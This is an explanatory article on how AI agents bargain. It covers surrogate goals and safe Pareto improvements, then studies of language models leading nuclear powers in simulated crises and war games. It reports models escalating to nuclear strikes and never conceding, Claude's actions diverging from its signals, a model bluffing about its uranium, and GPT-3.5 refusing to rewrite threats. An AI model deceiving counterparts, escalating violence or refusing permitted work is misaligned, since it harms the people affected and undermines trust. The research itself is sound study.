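The plan fails if Bob's agent notices that burning money doesn't hurt Bob and refuses to give in, because Alice would then go back to threatening him with the adverts. Alice also has to believe that the agent has the new goal. And since she is indifferent between the two threats, Bob may need to make his agent slightly more responsive to the threat of burning money, so that she has a reason to switch.

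Agents can also agree on what happens if they fail to reach a deal. In another example from the agenda, two AIs are negotiating over what values to give a successor. One demands half the influence. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Under a safe Pareto improvement, both keep their demands, but if they fail to agree, they either fight without the device or simulate the war and accept its result.

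With either approach, the agents still don't concede, but they lose less when their incompatible demands clash. That could encourage them to demand more, much as insurance can make people careless. A counterpart might therefore take part only if it can verify that the other side's demands haven't risen. The counterpart would have more trouble ruling out that an agent demanded 60% because it expected this protection, and would otherwise have asked for 50%. Agents might also favour different safe Pareto improvements and have to bargain over which to use.

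### Surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues published what they describe as the first experiments on the idea, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much money as the rumours would cost the restaurant. The model has to decide whether to give in.

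The goal was for each model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training on examples teaches the model to respond in the same way to both kinds of threat.
- **Three steps.** One prompt asks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. If so, a second asks the model to rewrite it as an ordinary threat. A third asks for a response to the rewritten version, without mentioning surrogate goals.
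- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, except that the researchers fine-tune the model that rewrites the threat.

The three-step method uses separate prompts so that the model can't reason that the threat is harmless. The prompt for its decision presents the threat as an ordinary one.

Fine-tuning produced the closest match, and the three-step method was nearly as close. Simple prompting did much worse on every model. It also changed how the models responded to ordinary threats, while the other methods left those responses almost unchanged.

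A surrogate goal can have side effects if the agent starts to care about burning money in general. To test this, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1% to 5%, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. Simple prompting changed them by just over 5%, or by more than 10% if the model couldn't reason in writing first. Simple prompting also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it didn't lower GPT-4's scores.

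The three-step method therefore seems the best of the four, although it didn't work reliably with GPT-3.5. The model often refused to rewrite the threats, so the researchers got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

In early trials, the models responded to threats less sensibly than the method assumes. Some never gave in, and others gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as often as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the prompts until the models gave in to some real threats and refused pointless ones. The experiment therefore shows that a model can treat two threats alike, but it doesn't show that the model makes good decisions about either.

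The study also had no second agent choosing whether to threaten to run adverts or to burn money, so its results don't show whether a real Alice would switch. Language models do make threats in simulated nuclear crises, but this study didn't give a threatening model a surrogate goal to target. The threatened model could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary equivalent. A real target might respond to adverts by running its own, and that response has no obvious equivalent when someone burns money.

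Although the paper is recent, the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the other models named in the paper, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are of similar age. Newer models follow complicated instructions much better, so simple prompting might now work better. They might also be more likely to identify a surrogate threat as harmless and ignore it.

### Keeping the option open

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but it studies them anyway because early AIs or their developers could rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misaligned AI, but if a war had killed the people who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The center's agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the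 AI can't reach anyone.

The agenda has three parts. In the first, researchers test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or make clear mistakes when they reason about safe Pareto improvements. In the second, which is theoretical, they study when an agent would choose to take part in such an improvement. Existing proofs assume that the agents commit independently of each other and can check how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. The researchers want to know what happens when one side moves first, as in a commitment race. They also plan to urge AI companies to take steps that require little effort and keep safe Pareto improvements possible. In the third part, they prepare for AI systems to do more of the research. So far, the center has found current models mostly poor at this kind of conceptual reasoning,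 even with a lot of background material.

DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) sets out how to run the tests, including what should count as a clear mistake. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* says the center has also reported initial results on models' willingness to make commitments of this kind, and is building a benchmark of how well they understand the subject. Its main constraint is staff, and the center's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals* puts the total effort in the field at about two and a half full-time researchers. The center scheduled a four-week online course for August 2026 to find more researchers, and plans to hire.

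## Refusal to give ground in simulated wars and crises

Two agents that commit to incompatible demands can end up in a fight that neither wanted. States run the same risk, and political scientists have long asked why they fight when they could agree on terms and avoid the losses of a war. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the best-known answer.

Suppose two countries both want a territory worth 100. In a war, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 20 from the fighting. Each therefore expects 50 − 20 = 30 from war, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 30. The zone of possible agreement runs from 30 to 70. Its width of 40 equals the combined losses that the two sides avoid by settling.

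Both sides can still gain from a deal when one is stronger. A country with an 80% chance of winning expects 60 from war, while its rival expects 0. Any split that gives the stronger country between 60 and 100 is better than war for both, so the weaker one does best by giving up most of the territory.

Fearon argued that rational leaders might still fight if they have private information, can't commit to a deal or can't divide what they are fighting over. With private information, each side might believe it has an 80% chance of winning. Each would then want at least 60% of the prize, and no split gives both sides that much. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

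The commitment problem arises when the balance of power is shifting. Suppose the odds are even today, but one country will have a 95% chance of winning next year. It will then expect 75 from war, so it will leave its rival at most 25, but the rival can expect 30 by fighting now. The rising country could promise not to use its future strength, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. An advantage for whoever attacks first creates a similar problem. If a surprise attack wins 80% of the time, each side expects 60 from attacking first, and no split gives both of them 60.

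If the territory can't be divided, one side gets nothing, so it would rather fight for an expected payoff of 30. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, because states can usually compensate that side in some other way.

Unless one of these obstacles is in the way, a strong optimizer should settle. In simulated wars, language models have seldom done so.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

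*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through a crisis. One country had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. The study appeared in February 2026, and newer models have since surpassed all three.

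Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The two models chose at the same time, from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic pressure and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. They saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers the simulation used to rank them.

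Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to unconditional withdrawal with reparations. No model chose any of them. The mildest action the models chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times (6.9% of choices). Some of these moves may have been real concessions by a side that had advanced, but at least one was not, because Claude opened a game with it, before it had anything to give back.

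The models did reduce violence. GPT-5.2 once signaled a nuclear threat and then launched only a conventional assault. When it played itself in a dispute over alliances, neither side went further in 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. But a country can fight less and still claim the whole territory. In *Shall we play a game?*, his summary of the study, Payne (2026) says that models facing defeat "escalated or died trying".

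Deadlines reversed the ranking. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 usually held back when there was no deadline, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. It used nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that the alternative to a nuclear strike was "certain strategic defeat", so it made a limited strike and won.

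Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint, which only the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He can't test this without access to the training. The deadline games also had different storylines from the others, including an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, so the deadline may not have been the only cause. Each cell of the table is based on at most eight games.

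### Signals and threats

Claude's actions matched its signals about 72% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Gemini. Claude was most reliable when little was at stake, with 84% of its low-level actions matching its signals. Its more violent actions usually went further than it had signaled, 70% of the time at the middle levels and 60% at the highest. Good Diplomacy players do something similar when they keep small promises for years and break a big one near the end.

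However, it's doubtful that these signals could deceive opponents much. According to the paper's account of the decision process, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn, together with the other's action. If that's right, a false signal couldn't mislead the opponent about the turn it referred to, and could only affect how much the opponent trusted later signals. But another passage in the paper describes the signals as a way to communicate within a turn.

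The models seldom gave in to conditional threats. They issued 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the other side de-escalated on the next turn 77 times (27%). GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34, with similar success. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included warnings as well as strikes. For actual nuclear strikes, the paper gives the de-escalation rate as 18% in one place and 14% in another.

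These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often models de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. A rate of 10% would mean the threats worked fairly well, while 40% would mean they backfired.

To imitate accidents, the simulation also randomly replaced some nuclear-level actions with more violent ones. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two were accidents after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper's charts count these accidents as GPT-5.2's behavior, although the paper's text identifies them as accidents.

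### Whether a concession could have paid

It's tempting to conclude from these results that capable models don't concede. But that depends on whether conceding would have gained them anything.

Under the rules, the side that took the more violent action each turn generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A five-point lead in territory won the game outright, and if a deadline came first, the side with more territory won. Surrender counted as a defeat. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but neither surviving forces nor lives saved counted towards the result.

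The rules included no way to end a game by agreement. One of the eight unused options was to cease military activity and propose a ceasefire, but the game would have continued even if the other side had stopped fighting too. Some games also began with one side slightly behind, so in a game with a deadline, that side would have lost if neither side had acted. The rules assigned no value to settlements, so no settlement was worth more than losing.

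In Fearon's example, this is like setting the cost of war to zero. Each side then expects 50 from fighting, and the zone of possible agreement shrinks to an even split. If the winner takes everything, that split is also unavailable.

The models saw the territorial balance, and GPT-5.2 described territory as "the only victory metric" in one game. The prompt for the mineral dispute specified that the winner would take everything, with no partial victory. But Payne acknowledges that the code never specifies what the leaders should maximize. A model could therefore tell that falling behind meant defeat, but it couldn't calculate what a particular concession was worth.

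Several of the scenarios also contained the obstacles that Fearon identified. The minerals could not be divided. Two scenarios had a rising power challenge a declining one, and in another, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. The alliance scenario included a warning that backing down would drive allies away. A rational leader might well refuse to concede in these situations.

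A model that cared about the people in the story would have had a reason to settle, whatever the rules rewarded. GPT-5.2 seems to have cared somewhat about them, since it tried to limit its strikes to military targets. The results therefore suggest that the models put winning above avoiding a nuclear war, or that they treated the crisis as a game. They are weak evidence about whether the same models would concede when conceding would improve their own result.

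The newsletter post *Trigger-Happy AI?*, which its author drafted with the help of several AI models, makes a similar criticism. It argues that ruthlessness was the rational response to a zero-sum game that didn't reward peacemaking. It also objects to calling Claude Sonnet 4 a frontier model, since Anthropic had already released Sonnet 4.5. In *Shall we play a game?*, a Hacker News discussion of the study posted by nick238, a commenter quotes a line from the simulation's code that calls nuclear options potentially "important strategic tools". That line could have encouraged nuclear strikes, but it doesn't explain why the models avoided even symbolic concessions.

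Payne doesn't answer the zero-sum criticism, and even says that territory stands for any competition in which one side's gain is the other's loss. He does respond to the charge that the Cold War setting led the models to copy historical patterns instead of reasoning strategically. He argues that the setting can't have dictated what the three models did, because they behaved very differently in it. This argument is reasonable for the differences between the models, but less convincing for the refusal to concede, which all three had in common and which the shared rules could explain.

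Payne thinks the results matter even though nobody plans to let a chatbot launch missiles. He says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that models already support human strategists and will do so more as they improve. An adviser that never recommended a concession could do harm without controlling any weapons. However, the simulation tested models as leaders, not advisers, and had no human players for comparison.

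### A war game with points for peace

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) gave peace and surrender a definite value. Two models build mines, tanks and nuclear silos on a small map, and each tries to destroy the other's base. Neither can see most of the enemy's territory or how much uranium the enemy has. The June 2026 study covers 54 matches between 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

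A win is worth 3 points and a defeat nothing. If the players agree to peace, the match ends at once and each gets 1 point. If one capitulates by accepting the other's ultimatum, it gets half a point and the other gets 3. If both launch nuclear weapons on the same turn, both get nothing. The prompt explains these rules, so the models had the information that Payne's models lacked.

| Proposal | Times made | Times accepted |
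|---|---|---|
| Peace | 14 | 1 |
| Three-turn ceasefire | 46 | 3 |
| Ultimatum | 59 | 3 |

Of the 54 matches, 46 ended with a nuclear strike, 4 with a conquest by tanks, 3 with an accepted ultimatum and 1 with peace.

Refusing peace was usually sensible under this scoring. A player with a probability *p* of winning expects about 3*p* points from fighting on, so it should accept peace, which is worth 1 point, only if its chance is below one in three. If somebody always wins, the two players' chances add up to 1, so they can't both think their own is below one in three unless they judge the position differently. A decisive match awards 3 points in total and a peace only 2, so a settlement loses a point here, whereas in Fearon's example it saves 40.

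The players never destroyed each other in the 54 matches. Peace would be attractive if they feared this outcome. If they expected it in half of all matches and had equal chances of winning the rest, fighting would be worth an average of only 0.75 points to each.

The models also had good reason to distrust ceasefires. A ceasefire stops attacks by tanks and aircraft but still allows a nuclear launch, which then requires extra uranium. A ceasefire therefore helps whichever side is closer to having a bomb.

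Accepting an ultimatum makes sense when a player's chance of winning is below one in six, since 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. In 50 matches, the loser fought on and got nothing, so some losers probably held out too long. But losers often couldn't tell how bad their position was, because they didn't know how much uranium the enemy had and never got any warning of the launch. Messages didn't help much either. Near the end of a match, 28% of the losers' messages contained threats or boasts, compared with 27% of the winners'.

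The only peace came after DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium, enough for a bomb, when it had 24. It offered a choice between a draw and defeat, and GLM 5.2, which had only 11 units, accepted the draw. Ricci treats this as the one successful case of deterrence through messages. The draw was a good deal for GLM 5.2, which got 1 point when it would probably have got none. DeepSeek V4 Pro may have been wrong to offer it, because it was close to winning 3 points. It needed one more unit of uranium for a bomb, had a working silo and knew where the enemy's base was.

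The prompt may also have discouraged settlements. It gave the models the goal of destroying the enemy's base and presented peace only as a way to force a draw. The number of matches per model also ranged from 3 to 15, so the results can't show whether stronger models concede less.

### Attacking or waiting

In Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), each player either attacks or does nothing in each round, and the first attack ends the game. A player does best by attacking while the other does nothing, second best if neither attacks, third best if both attack, and worst by doing nothing while the other attacks. Peace is therefore better for both players than both attacking, but each has a reason to strike first, which is Fearon's commitment problem.

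The study, from May 2026, used GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and unspecified versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Each model played 20 games under each of four sets of rules, apparently against copies of itself. In the basic version, two players didn't know how many rounds there would be and couldn't communicate. The other three versions added a third player, told the players there would be exactly ten rounds, or let them send messages. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in an attack.

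| Model | Basic version | Three players | Ten rounds, known | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81 | 100 | 43 |

In this experiment, the same model was peaceful or aggressive depending on the rules. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the basic version, but when its two copies knew when the game would end, at least one of them attacked in every game. Doing nothing isn't a concession here, because neither player has demanded anything yet.

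The models often explained those attacks by backward induction. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the tenth round, so nobody can expect a reward for holding back in the ninth, and so on to the first. This reasoning can leave both players with far fewer points. Suppose each round of peace is worth 3 points to each player and an attack by both is worth 1. Two players who attack immediately get 1 point each, while two who wait until the last round get 9 × 3 + 1 = 28. The prompt ranked the results without giving them numbers and didn't specify whether payoffs added up over the rounds, so we can't tell how much the models lost by attacking early.

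In the basic version, peace and immediate attack can both be stable. A player who expects the other to wait may gain more from many peaceful rounds than from one successful attack, while a player who expects an attack should attack too. GPT-5's aggression and Claude Sonnet's restraint were therefore both reasonable responses to a copy of the same model. The experiment doesn't show how the two models would have done against each other.

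Allowing messages reduced the number of attacks, but the content of the messages can't explain most of the reduction. Players chose their first action before they could read any message, and nearly all the attacks came in the first round, 51 of 52 in the basic version and 33 of 34 with messages. The models must have held back because they expected to talk, or because the prompt mentioned communication. In later rounds, some used messages to try to make peace last. One copy of GPT-5 proposed that each player announce any attack one round in advance, so that neither would have to fear a surprise.
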